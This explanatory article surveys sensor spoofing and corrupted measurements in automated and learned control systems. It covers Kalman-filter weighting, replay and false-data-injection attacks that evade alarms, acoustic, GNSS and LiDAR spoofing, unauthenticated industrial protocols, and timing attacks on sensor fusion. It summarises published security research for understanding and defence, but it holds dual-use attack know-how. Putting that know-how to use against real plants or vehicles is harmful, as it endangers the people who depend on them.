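# Sensor Spoofing and Corrupted Measurements in AI-Based Control Systems

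## What is sensor spoofing, and how does an automated controller use its measurements?

Sensor spoofing means deliberately making a system accept a false but plausible measurement. The system is usually an automated controller, such as the autopilot of a drone, the software that drives a car, or the small computer that opens and closes valves in a waterworks. The controller's only information about the physical world comes from its sensors. A measurement is the number or data frame that a sensor reports, as distinct from the true physical quantity, such as the actual height of the water or position of the drone. The two normally agree closely, but someone who can make them differ can steer the machine without touching its software, which continues to work correctly. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), give the example of a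 drone that lands because a false position has placed it inside a no-fly zone.

### The closed loop

In a water tank with a level sensor and a pump, the physical process is the water rising and falling, and the sensor turns the water's height into a number. An estimator combines that number with earlier ones and a model of the tank to produce a state estimate, which is the system's best current guess of the true condition. The controller compares the estimate with a target and picks an action, which an actuator (here the pump) carries out. The action changes the water level and therefore the next measurement. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025) finds the same structure in drones, cars, factories and medical devices, usually with a communication network carrying readings and commands between the parts.

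Two lines of algebra describe the loop:

x' = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + a

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the true physical condition now, and x' is the state one time step later. The control action is u. The matrix A describes how the state changes without any control action, and B describes how strongly the action changes it. In the second line, y is the measurement that reaches the controller, C specifies which parts of the state the sensors measure and in what units, and a is the falsified part of the measurement, which is zero when there is no tampering. For the tank, x is the level in metres and u is the volume pumped in or out. A is 1 because the level stays the same when no water is pumped, B converts volume into height, and C is 1 because the sensor reports metres.

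Fuller versions, such as the one in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012), add random noise to both lines and let the attacker alter the commands to the actuators as well. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) writes the falsified part as e, whose entry is zero for an untouched sensor and can take any value at any moment for a captured one. The older engineering theory of faults instead assumes that disturbances stay within known bounds or follow a known probability distribution. Fawzi and colleagues also point out that the same term covers tampering with the sensor and with the link that carries its signal. The controller receives only the sum y and cannot separate it into Cx and a from a single reading.

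### How much weight a measurement gets

Sensors are noisy, so many controllers smooth the raw reading before they act on it. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which updates a state estimate by weighting each new measurement according to its assumed uncertainty. For a single quantity the update is:

new estimate = prediction + K(y − prediction), with K = P/(P + R)

The prediction is the previous estimate carried forward one step by the model. The difference in the bracket is the residual, which USAFA ECE's course notes *Block 4 — Scalar Kalman Filter* call the innovation, meaning the new information in the measurement. The online tutorial *The Kalman Gain* defines P as the variance of the prior estimate, or how far off the prediction may be, and R as the variance of the measurement noise, or how widely uncorrupted readings from this sensor scatter around the true value. A large P pushes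 K towards 1, which keeps the estimate close to the measurement, while a large R pushes K towards 0, which keeps it close to the prediction.

Suppose P is 0.04 and R is 0.01 (both in square metres), so that K is 0.8. The prediction is 2.0 m and a false reading of 1.0 m arrives. The new estimate is 2.0 + 0.8 × (1.0 − 2.0), or 1.2 m. If K stays at 0.8, the pump stays off and the sensor keeps reporting 1.0 m, the next two estimates are 1.04 m and 1.008 m. With K at 0.2 the estimate falls more slowly, but after ten readings it is still down to about 1.1 m. The filter delays the effect of a persistent false reading but does not prevent it, because R describes scatter, which averages out over many readings, while a constant offset does not. Many systems raise an alarm when the residual grows too large, but an attacker can often keep it below the threshold.

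### Where learning enters

A tank like this needs no AI. In more complicated machines, learned components turn up at four places in the loop.

The first step is perception, in which a neural network turns pixels from a camera or points from a laser scanner (LiDAR) into objects and distances that the rest of the system can use. Xu and colleagues describe how fake laser points can make an object detector register an obstacle that does not exist, causing the planning software to brake hard on a highway. An error can also spread through the control loop from one sensor to another. In a second case they describe, false motion data trigger an unneeded correction for camera shake, which blurs the image and leads the network to misclassify an object.

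Machine learning is also used for estimation and forecasting. A Kalman filter's equations may describe the real process only crudely, and *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (Eldar, 2024) reviews ways to compensate with a neural network. One well-known design, KalmanNet, keeps the predict-and-correct steps but uses a trained network to compute the gain K. Forecasting models, such as those for water demand, make related predictions further ahead in time.

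The policy, the rule that maps observations to control actions, can itself be a neural network. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced that a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) had run a chemical plant for 35 days, operating valves that staff had previously adjusted by hand. According to Control Global's *Yokogawa, JSR run chemical plant with AI for 35 days* (2022), part of its task was to keep the liquid in a distillation column at an appropriate level, an industrial version of the tank problem. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant officially adopted the system the following year. These are the company's own accounts, but they suggest that learned control is already in use outside the laboratory.

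Finally, anomaly detection software watches for readings that do not fit. Teixeira and colleagues place their detector, which uses a Kalman filter, beside the controller, where it receives only the incoming measurements and the outgoing commands. A learned detector replaces the filter's equations with a network trained on records of normal operation, but it depends on the same measurements, y, if it sits in the same place. One false measurement can therefore reach the estimator, the policy and the detector.

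All four kinds of component need far more data than the classical filter. An engineer can specify that filter by writing down A, B, C and two variances, but a network has to learn the equivalent from examples, which are hard to collect. *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) describes a training set for a filter of the KalmanNet type that pairs each sequence of observations with the true course of the state, so someone must record the sensors and also determine the true state independently. A policy needs records or simulations of many actions and their results. A detector needs enough data from normal operation to cover start-ups, heavy loads and cold nights, or it will raise an alarm at each of them. The need for data continues after installation because machines change. Bulusu mentions pumps and valves that degrade and drones whose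 inertia shifts with their payload. A model fitted to a pump last year will gradually become inaccurate as the pump wears.

### Spoofing, jamming, injection, replay and plain faults

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, distinguish two aims an attacker may have. Spoofing makes the sensor produce a reading that looks legitimate but is wrong. Jamming leaves the system with no usable reading, for instance by overwhelming an ultrasonic distance sensor with noise. Xu and colleagues leave jamming out of their survey because it gives the attacker less control over what the machine does next and is generally easy to notice.

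The line between blocking a measurement and falsifying it is blurred, because a digital controller often fills a gap with the last value it received. Teixeira and colleagues therefore model a blocked channel as one where a, the value added to the true reading, equals the old reading minus the current one. They tested this kind of attack on a laboratory rig of four connected water tanks under wireless control, blocking each packet from both sensors with a probability of 90 per cent. The levels hardly moved and no alarm sounded. The tanks were holding a constant level at the time, so an old reading was nearly as good as a new one. A drone in a gust of wind would be harder to control with old readings, because its motion changes quickly.

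False data injection alters measurements after the sensor has produced them, usually on a network. In a replay attack, the attacker replaces current measurements with recorded genuine ones. On the same rig, the researchers began replaying old data from one sensor, opened a tap ten seconds later, emptied a tank and closed the tap. They kept replaying the data until the level had recovered, and no alarm went off. Replaying data requires no knowledge of the plant's equations, but choosing the tap required some knowledge of the plumbing, because the missing water must not show up on a sensor that is still reporting real measurements.

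In the broad sense, spoofing includes both injection and replay, but many researchers use the word only for attacks at the sensor itself. In Xu and colleagues' survey, for example, the attacker cannot enter the vehicle's software and can only change the surroundings or interfere with the sensor's data.

Measurements can become corrupted by accident when sensors drift, connectors corrode, or technicians enter the wrong calibration. A worn sensor and a compromised one can produce exactly the same a in the equation. However, an attacker chooses the size and timing of a, and can falsify several sensors so that their readings agree, which accidental faults would produce only by chance. The table shows the path of a measurement from the physical world to the archive.

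| Point on the data path | Deliberate corruption | Accidental corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings of the sensor | Spoofing with false signals or altered objects; jamming | Fog, vibration, stray radio interference |
| Inside the sensor: transducer, amplifier, filter, digitiser, power supply | Spoofing with sound, light or radio energy that the circuits should have rejected | Drift, wear, miscalibration |
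| Cable or network | False data injection, replay, blocked messages | Delay, lost packets |
| Controller's memory and firmware | Altered values or code | Flipped bits, software errors |
| Stored records | Altered logs or training data | Disk errors, wrong labels or times |

### A tank that overflows

A controller keeps the water in a tank at 2.0 m, and the rim is at 2.8 m. The sensor then starts to read 1.0 m too low, so a is −1.0. The display shows 1.0 m when the true level is 2.0 m, and the controller starts the pump. The pump would stop only when the display reached 2.0 m, but that requires a true level of 3.0 m, which is 0.2 m above the rim. The tank overflows when the display shows 1.8 m, and the pump keeps running.

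A sudden drop of a metre on the display might make an operator suspicious, but an error that grows slowly causes no such drop. Each time the reading falls by a centimetre, the controller adds a centimetre of water, so the display stays at 2.0 m even when the error reaches 0.8 m and the tank overflows.

Feedback stops adjusting when the measurement, y = x + a, equals the target of 2.0 m. The controller therefore brings the true level x to 2.0 − a, or 3.0 m. The water level is off by the full sensor error with its sign reversed, so a sensor that read too high would cause the controller to drain water from the tank. A less accurate controller that closed only half the gap would have stopped at 2.5 m and left the floor dry. The result is the same for a textbook formula or a neural network, provided the controller brings y to the target.

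Teixeira and colleagues caused a real overflow like this on their rig. They slowly added a false offset to one level sensor until it read about 9.4 units too low on a scale of 0 to 30, along with a smaller offset to one pump command. After roughly two and a half minutes, a different tank fed by the same pump overflowed. The researchers then removed the offsets and the levels returned to normal, without triggering an alarm at any point.

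An accident had the same effect at the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri, which pumps water up to a hilltop reservoir and releases it to generate power. In 2005 the pipe that held the reservoir's pressure sensors worked loose, and the sensors began to read about four feet low. On the morning of 14 December, an operator stopped the last pump by hand when the display showed the water at an elevation of 1,593.7 feet, following instructions to stop just short of the automatic cut-off at 1,594. The lowest part of the wall stood at about 1,597 feet, so the display implied more than three feet to spare. But the water had probably reached about 1,597.7 feet and was already running over, according to *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), the findings of an independent panel appointed by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The embankment gave way and the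 reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes.

The plant's owner had noticed in October that the readings ran low and had lowered the cut-off by two feet, about half of what the error required. The plant also had two backup probes meant to stop the pumps on contact with water, but FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) found that the probes sat higher than the lowest point of the wall.

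## How can a measurement be falsified at the sensor itself?

The false readings at Taum Sauk came from a loose pipe. An attacker can cause the same kind of error from a distance, because a sensor turns whatever energy reaches it into a number that does not show where the energy came from. In a modern sensor, a transducer converts a physical quantity into a weak voltage, which further circuits amplify, filter and digitise. Each of these parts can respond to inputs its designers did not intend it to measure.

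Xiao and colleagues classify these weaknesses by comparing a sensor's intended behaviour with what its components actually do. A microphone is meant to turn audible sound into a recording, which they call its in-band behaviour. It also turns ultrasound, and even a flickering laser beam, into a recording, which they call out-of-band vulnerabilities. Ultrasound is the right kind of energy but outside the intended frequency range, while laser light is a different kind of energy. An attacker can also stay in band by imitating the signal the sensor expects, as in satellite navigation and LiDAR spoofing. The survey leaves out LiDAR spoofing because it is in-band.

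### Signals outside the intended range

A signal that is too strong saturates the sensor, and the output stays at its maximum even if the input grows. Saturation in an amplifier can also produce a false value that looks normal. If a rapidly alternating signal reaches the amplifier's upper limit but not its lower one, the amplifier flattens the peaks and leaves the troughs intact, which moves the average away from zero. A later filter removes the alternation but keeps the average, so the controller receives a constant error, like the one that made the tank overflow.

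Signals at frequencies a sensor is not meant to measure can still affect its output in several ways. Real amplifiers are slightly nonlinear, so their output includes a small term proportional to the square of the input. Squaring the sum of two tones creates a new tone at the difference between their frequencies, so ultrasonic tones at 40 and 41 kHz can produce an audible 1 kHz tone in a microphone's output. Filters weaken unwanted frequencies but do not remove them completely, so a strong enough signal still gets through.

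Aliasing happens when the digitiser samples a signal too seldom. Suppose a sensor takes 200 samples per second and a vibration of 201 Hz reaches it. Between one sample and the next, the vibration completes 1.005 cycles. The whole cycle leaves no trace in the data, and each sample lands 0.005 of a cycle further along than the one before. After 200 samples, or one second, these small steps add up to one cycle, so the data show a smooth oscillation at 1 Hz. For a tone of frequency F and a sampling rate S, the rule is:

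apparent frequency = |F − kS|, where k is the whole number nearest to F/S

Software cannot filter out the false signal because it now varies as slowly as a real movement. If the tone is at exactly 200 Hz, every sample lands on the same point of its cycle, so the tone becomes a constant offset.

### Signals from another physical field

Sound can make a sensor's tiny mechanical parts resonate. Its wires act as antennas for radio signals, and the voltage they pick up adds to the real one. This effect is strongest when a wire's length is close to a quarter of the signal's wavelength. Light can heat a microphone's diaphragm and make it move, and *Light Commands* (2020) used a laser in this way to inject voice commands into voice-controlled devices. Heat has not yet been used as an attack signal because it is hard to deliver over a distance and to change quickly.

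Ordinary testing rarely uncovers these responses. Xiao and colleagues point out that manufacturers mostly test accuracy with the signals a sensor is meant to measure, and that tests for electromagnetic interference cover only certain frequencies. Datasheets therefore omit the problem. Some combinations of signal and sensor are harmless in practice, though. For example, radio interference seldom affects the smallest motion sensors, probably because only wavelengths close to the infrared would couple into structures a few micrometres across.

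### Satellite navigation

A GNSS receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts a known code, and the receiver shifts its own copy until the two line up. The shift gives the travel time and therefore the distance to the satellite. A timing error of one microsecond changes that distance by about 300 metres. With distances to several satellites, the receiver can solve for its position and the error of its own clock.

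Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, use the same formula to describe forged and genuine signals. The attacker chooses the forged signal's delay, power, frequency and phase, and sometimes its message. The codes and formats of civilian signals are public, and genuine signals arrive weaker than the receiver's thermal noise, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them.

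A crude attack broadcasts a stronger imitation of the satellite signals, often after jamming has made the receiver lose the real ones, as *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* (2025) explains. The computed position or time may then jump. A carry-off attack takes over the receiver gradually. The attacker first aligns the false signals with the genuine ones, then raises their power until the receiver tracks them, and only then changes their delays. *SPREE* (2016) describes an intermediate stage in which the receiver has locked on to the attacker's signals but its computed location and time have not changed.

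An attacker can also record genuine satellite signals and rebroadcast them. The receiver then computes the position of the antenna that recorded them and a time that lags the true time. A receiver with an accurate clock can detect this lag, but delaying each satellite's signal separately can change the position without changing the time. Digital signatures do not prevent this, because a rebroadcast message still carries a valid signature, the weakness that gives *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (2022) its title. Most receivers do not yet support authentication, according to *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025).

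Estimates of the difficulty vary. *Cryptography Is Not Enough* puts the necessary hardware at less than $100, while *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) cites a standard catalogue of attack patterns that rates carry-off as highly unlikely because of the knowledge and materials it requires. The two assessments are probably compatible, since forging signals has become cheap but aligning them with what a particular moving antenna is receiving is still difficult.

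Crude spoofing requires so little that it can happen by accident. At a navigation conference in Portland in 2017, someone left a signal simulator improperly terminated, and phones within about ten metres reported the wrong date or time. Argo and colleagues also describe a deliberate test in which researchers spoofed the phone giving a driver directions. The driver ended up as much as a kilometre from the destination without noticing.

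### Motion sensors and sound

Drones, phones and self-balancing scooters measure their movement with micro-electro-mechanical (MEMS) sensors. A MEMS accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs and electrodes that measure how far the mass moves. A MEMS gyroscope uses a similar structure to measure rotation. Sound at the structure's natural frequency, typically several kilohertz for accelerometers and above 19 kHz for gyroscopes, shakes the mass. The electronics often take only tens or hundreds of samples per second, too few to capture such a fast vibration correctly, so it reaches the controller as a false signal at a lower frequency, called an alias.

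Disrupting such a sensor is much easier than using it to steer. Researchers have crashed a drone by playing a resonant tone at its gyroscope. A single tone makes the reading swing equally in both directions, which *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) classes as denial of service. A controller computes its heading by adding up rotation rates over time, so equal swings cancel out, but a false rate of 2 degrees per second in one direction would turn the computed heading by 60 degrees in half a minute.

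An attacker could try to hold the false reading constant by choosing a tone at an exact multiple of the sampling rate. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Injected and Delivered*, explain why this tends to fail in real devices. A tone of 20,000 Hz is exactly 100 times a sampling rate of 200 Hz, so it should produce a constant reading. If the sensor's clock drifts to 200.01 samples per second, the nearest multiple becomes 20,001 Hz and the false reading oscillates once per second. They found that an attacker can work around the drift by varying the loudness so that swings in one direction are larger, or by changing the pitch partway through a swing, which reverses the false signal before it crosses to the other side.

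Of the 25 devices tested, 23 reacted to sound and 17, including self-balancing transporters and virtual-reality headsets, could be controlled to some degree. The threat model assumed an attacker several metres away who could study an identical device beforehand. Clipping in the amplifier can also produce a constant false reading, which *Siren Song* (2025), a study of acoustic attacks on headsets, distinguishes from the kind that relies on sampling. Closed-loop control gives some protection against plain oscillation, and Xiao and colleagues cite flight controllers that are immune to most disturbances above about 5 Hz. It does not help against a slow, one-sided error, because the controller will try to correct it.

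### LiDAR

A LiDAR fires a laser pulse and times the echo. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time, so an echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds late puts a point 15 metres too far away. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) points out that any light that arrives while the receiver is active can pass for an echo. An attacker can therefore inject points where there is nothing, or suppress a real object's points.

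To inject a chosen shape, the attacker has to know when and in which direction the LiDAR will fire next. The first published attack, in 2015, only sent pulses back and could not make an object appear closer than the attacker's own device. Later researchers synchronised their lasers with the scan, but nearly all of them tested only one model, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine models, three older and six newer. With better optics, they injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees of the VLP-16's view. Imitating a car close ahead takes only about 2,000 points across 15 degrees.

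The VLP-16 was the only model on which the researchers could choose the shape the false points formed. Another older Velodyne fires two lasers at once, so the false points appeared in pairs at equal distances. The newer units had features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other. One of these, timing randomisation, varies when each shot fires, which makes the distance of a false point unpredictable. The standard deviation of that distance ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres, depending on the model. Another, pulse fingerprinting, gives each shot a signature, which in the Hesai XT32 seems to be the gap between two pulses. Random pulses still matched that gap often enough to inject 113 points.

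Suppression needs less precision. Sato and colleagues fired pulses at a higher rate than the LiDAR, so false echoes arrived with every measurement and the points jumped to random distances. In one test, the object detector in Baidu's Apollo driving software missed five real cars for more than ten seconds. The attack doesn't require predicting when the LiDAR will fire, so it also works against timing randomisation, though less well. Its success rate against object detectors was 35 per cent lower on average with a randomised unit than with the VLP-16. In simulated drives, a car with a randomised LiDAR still hit the vehicle ahead in all ten trials when the attack began at 17 metres or more, while a car with the fingerprinted XT32 never did. An Ouster unit also lost only 28 points, but the researchers had no laser diode for its unusual wavelength, so the result is weak evidence that it is secure.

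Fingerprinting soon proved weaker than this suggested. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used partial knowledge of the scan to let their laser cool between bursts, so they could send pulses at more than 25 times the earlier rate. At that rate, pulses often match the signature by chance. The attack removed over 96 per cent of the points within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high on all three commercial units they tested.

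A more complex signature would be harder to match, but eye safety limits the laser's total power. Dividing that power among N pulses cuts the range by a factor of about √N, so a signature of four pulses would halve it. Software that has only the points can do little to repair the damage afterwards. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the corrupted points as nearly random noise, with no structure from which to recover the scene. The noise may make the attack detectable, since such a pattern rarely occurs naturally.

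### Misleading a robot about its own position

Many robots also use LiDAR to work out where they are. Their software aligns each new scan with earlier ones to infer how far the robot has moved. This step, called scan matching, is part of simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), researchers attacked a robot outdoors and caused position errors of several metres. Injection worked better in simulation, but suppression worked better on the real robot.

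Earlier attacks of this kind succeeded mainly in places with few features, because plentiful walls and corners keep the alignment stable. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcomes this by injecting a flat or L-shaped wall whose points all pull the alignment in the same direction. The attack also moves the wall steadily, keeping the shift between scans small enough that the software still matches the points, and the small errors accumulate.

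Nagata and colleagues simulated 100 positions for the attacker along each of three courses and counted an error of at least 3 metres as a success. The new method succeeded in 87.2 per cent of trials on average, compared with 22.8 per cent for a stationary, cylindrical wall. In an indoor test with real hardware the rate was close to 100 per cent, but that figure needs some caution because the hundred runs reprocessed recorded sensor data with different random seeds. The sensor was also a VLP-16, the model on which an attacker can draw almost any shape. They expect randomised timing or pulse signatures to limit the attack.

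### Cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors

A bright laser jams a camera by saturating its light-sensitive cells. Making the hardware report a particular false picture is harder. One indirect method is to blur the picture with false motion data, as mentioned earlier. According to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), most camera spoofing instead targets the software that interprets the picture, for example with specially designed eyeglasses that confuse facial recognition.

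Radar measures distance from the delay of radio echoes and speed from the shift in their frequency. In principle, a transmitter that could follow the radar's waveform closely enough would create a false distance or speed by returning a copy of the signal with a different delay or frequency. Ultrasonic sensors measure distance from echoes of sound, and researchers have saturated and spoofed the ones used in cars.

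### Objects placed in the scene

An attacker can falsify a measurement by changing the sensor's surroundings, without tampering with the sensor. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) placed ordinary mirrors, worth about $60 in total, in front of a LiDAR. If a mirror stands 10 metres away and reflects the beam on to an object 5 metres from the mirror, the pulse travels 15 metres each way. The LiDAR times the pulse correctly, but the software calculates the object's position as if the path were straight, so it places a phantom object 5 metres behind the mirror. A mirror tilted differently hides a real obstacle, such as a traffic cone, by deflecting the beam away from it. In tests with an experimental vehicle, the phantom objects triggered emergency braking.

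Xu and colleagues note that a laser, a specially shaped object and an ordinary object in the right place can all produce identical false points. The method still matters for defence, because a fingerprint check would accept the mirror's echoes, which came from the LiDAR's own laser. In *Navigating Threats*, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) likewise distinguish spoofing from the use of reflective objects and of objects shaped to fool a detector.

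### Range, knowledge and cost

Xiao and colleagues rate out-of-band attacks by how much the attacker must know about the sensor, the greatest distance at which anyone has demonstrated the attack, and the price and size of the equipment.

| Attack | Knowledge of the sensor | Longest demonstrated range | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound into microphones | None needed | About 20 m | Mostly cheap; longer range makes it less portable |
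| Sound into motion sensors | Resonant frequency | 7.7 m | Usually needs an audio amplifier, which limits portability |
| Bright laser into optical sensors | None needed | More than 10 m | Can cost under $100; needs a fixed mount to hold its aim at long range |
| Radio waves into wiring | Frequency the wiring picks up | Often 0.1 m or less | Bulky, often more than $10,000 |
| Interference through power or ground cables | Frequency the circuit picks up | More than 10 m along a cable | Varies widely |

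These distances are the best results from separate experiments, and according to the survey, researchers tend to choose conditions that favour the attack, so a device that works at 7 metres on a bench may be useless against a drone in flight. LiDAR spoofing was similarly limited until recently, with physical tests at 15 metres or less, but Sato and colleagues have since reached 110 metres, against moving vehicles. The acoustic, laser and LiDAR results described here come from researchers' own tests, but GNSS spoofing, which Xu and colleagues consider the most mature form of sensor spoofing, already affects ships and aircraft in ordinary service.

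## How are measurements corrupted in transmission, memory and storage?

The level sensor in the water tank may correctly report 2.0 m, but the number can still change before the controller uses it. In a large plant, the reading first crosses a local link called a field bus to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps and valves. A gateway PLC collects the readings from one part of the plant and forwards them to the supervisory software, or SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which coordinates the plant's parts and logs the readings. Mitra, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *ICS-Sniper* how operators increasingly host this software in the cloud, so messages between two parts of the same plant cross the public internet.

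Electrical noise can garble a message on the field bus, and a device on the same wires can forge one. Inside the PLC, a formula converts the sensor's voltage into metres, so a wrong constant or a corrupted memory cell changes the result. Someone on the network path can alter, delay, replay or discard messages. A faulty processor in the cloud can miscalculate, and anyone with write access to the historical database can edit the record. A garbled message spoils only one reading, but a wrong constant spoils every reading until someone corrects it.

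### Why so many links accept forged messages

Many industrial and vehicle protocols accept any message in the right format, whoever sent it. Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979 that is still widely used, has fields for a device's address and the operation to perform, but none for authenticating the sender. This omission mattered less when plants kept their control networks private, which gave remote attackers little access. Messages on the CAN bus, which has linked the computers in cars for decades, are labeled by content but also carry no proof of their sender. The classic CAN format leaves only eight bytes for data, too few for both a reading and a long authentication code.

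Newer vehicle technology often leaves messages unauthenticated too. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* notes that gPTP, which synchronises clocks on automotive Ethernet, has no cryptographic authentication because its designers aimed for precise timing. ROS 2, a framework through which a robot's programs exchange data, does not enforce authentication by default, so a malicious program that joins the network can publish readings under the LiDAR's name.

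Secure versions of Modbus and other industrial protocols now exist, but both ends of a link have to support them, and industrial equipment often stays in service for decades. Outsiders are searching for equipment that still uses the older versions. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, the security firm Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated attempts to read Modbus data at 14,426 internet addresses between September and November 2025. Attempts to write data came from only one machine. Attackers do not always need a software flaw to write data. In 2026, intruders at American utilities connected to exposed PLCs with the manufacturer's own configuration software and changed the values on operators' screens.

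### Checksums and authentication codes

Most protocols check for accidental errors with a checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the message and the receiver recomputes. Suppose the sensor reports the level in tenths of a metre, so that 2.0 m is sent as 20, and the checksum is the sum of the digits, which is 2. If noise turns the 20 into 30, the receiver gets 3 instead of 2 and discards the message. But the rule is public, so an attacker who wants to report 1.0 m sends 10 with the checksum 1, and the receiver accepts it. Real protocols use checksums that catch far more accidental errors, but an attacker can recompute those too.

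A keyed authentication code depends on a secret that only the sender and receiver share. Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers 37 and 58, and the rule is:

tag = (37 × reading + 58) mod 97

"Mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. For a reading of 20, the sum is 798, or 8 × 97 + 22, so the tag is 22. The tag for 10 would be 40. An attacker who knows the form of the rule and has seen the message 20 with its tag, but does not know the two secret numbers, can only guess the tag for 10. If the operator picked those numbers at random, the guess has a one in 97 chance of being right. A second genuine message would let the attacker solve for both numbers, so real codes use functions that resist this kind of calculation and tags long enough to make a correct guess very unlikely.

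An authentication code shows that a message came unchanged from a device with the key, but not that the reading is true, because the device will also attach a valid code to a spoofed reading. The code must also cover a counter or timestamp, or a replayed message will pass the check. Authentication codes cannot prevent messages from being delayed or lost.

### Late measurements

In a moving system, a correct measurement becomes wrong if it arrives late. When two cars approach each other at a combined 30 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 3 metres between frames of a LiDAR that scans ten times a second. Software that combines LiDAR points with camera pictures uses timestamps to pair frames from the same moment. Shahriar and colleagues studied DejaVu, an attack on this pairing. The attacker makes one sensor's data lag behind the other's by disturbing the clocks, forging timestamps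 or republishing old frames as new ones, but doesn't change the contents of the frames.

They first tested the effect on recorded drives, feeding frames up to five steps old into networks already trained by other researchers. MVXNet, which detects objects using both camera and LiDAR data, normally had a mean average precision of 84.1 out of 100 for cars. When the LiDAR data was one frame late, this fell by 88.5 per cent to 9.7. Delaying the camera data made almost no difference.

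Average precision counts a detection only if the predicted box overlaps the true one closely enough, so a box that trails a moving car by a metre or two counts as an error. The drop in the score for cars therefore does not mean that the network missed nine cars in ten. The score for pedestrians, who move more slowly, fell less, from 87.6 to 34.2, which fits this explanation. Misplacing a car can still cause a crash. BEVFusion, a more advanced network common in industrial driving software, did somewhat better when the LiDAR data was late, and its score for cars fell from 88.8 to 30.5. When the camera data was a frame late as well, the score fell to 9.6.

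Tracking, or following each object from frame to frame, depended more on the camera. With the camera three frames late, the accuracy of the tracking network MMF-JDT fell 73 per cent, from 82.1 to 22.1. When both sensors lagged by the same five frames, accuracy hardly changed, because the two streams still matched. But a car relying on that output would be reacting to a scene half a second old, a delay that the accuracy score evidently does not measure.

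The researchers tested how the attack affects driving by running it against Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated district of Tokyo. In one scenario, old LiDAR frames led the car into a head-on collision with a truck, and in another they made it brake for a vehicle that had already passed. The researchers have not tried the attack on a real vehicle, where an attacker would first need access to the internal network and detailed knowledge of it.

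### Missing measurements

Encryption hides a message's contents, but an attacker who controls a router can still see its timing and length. Mitra and colleagues used this information to disrupt a laboratory model of a six-stage water treatment plant. They built one version with simulated PLCs and another with real ones, and simulated the water and pumps in both. Each version was connected to SCADA in the cloud through an encrypted tunnel.

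Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) communicate in regular bursts, and the pattern changes when the plant changes state, for example when a tank is full and a pump has to stop. The messages sent around these changes coordinate different parts of the plant. The ICS-Sniper attack learns the pattern during one operating cycle, predicts the changes in a later cycle and blocks messages around them, which leaves the PLCs working with old values.

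In the version with simulated PLCs, 14 minutes of blocking delayed the start of clean-water pumping by about 15 minutes, although the attacker discarded less than 5 per cent of the cycle's packets. In a second attack, a valve that should have closed as soon as a pump stopped stayed open for another 9 minutes and 11 seconds. With real PLCs, one minute of blocking caused a two-minute delay.

Eight anomaly detectors monitored the network traffic and the plant's readings. In two of the five scenarios, none raised an alarm during the attack, and the traffic detectors and process detectors never both raised alarms in the same scenario. The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers discover a new cyber threat to water and energy networks* explains that the traffic detectors ran their checks only when a packet arrived, so a harmful absence of packets did not trigger them. The attack used only short delays,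 requires control of a router on the right path, and relies on the plant alternating between working and idle phases, a pattern that may be less clear in a refinery that runs continuously.

### Bit flips and the Airbus A320

A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, an error called a single event upset. Suppose the tank's PLC stores a level of 200 cm as the binary number 11001000. Flipping the last bit changes the level to 201 cm, and flipping the first changes it to 72 cm. The next reading overwrites this error, but it doesn't overwrite an error in a stored constant or in the program.

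On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down and lost about 100 feet. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record republished on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. In its *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), Airbus told airlines that the vulnerability affected one software version, L104, on the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which moves control surfaces on the tail and wings.

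European and American regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft it covered might need the work, which takes three hours per aircraft. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian space-weather centre, gives a worldwide total of around 6,000 aircraft.

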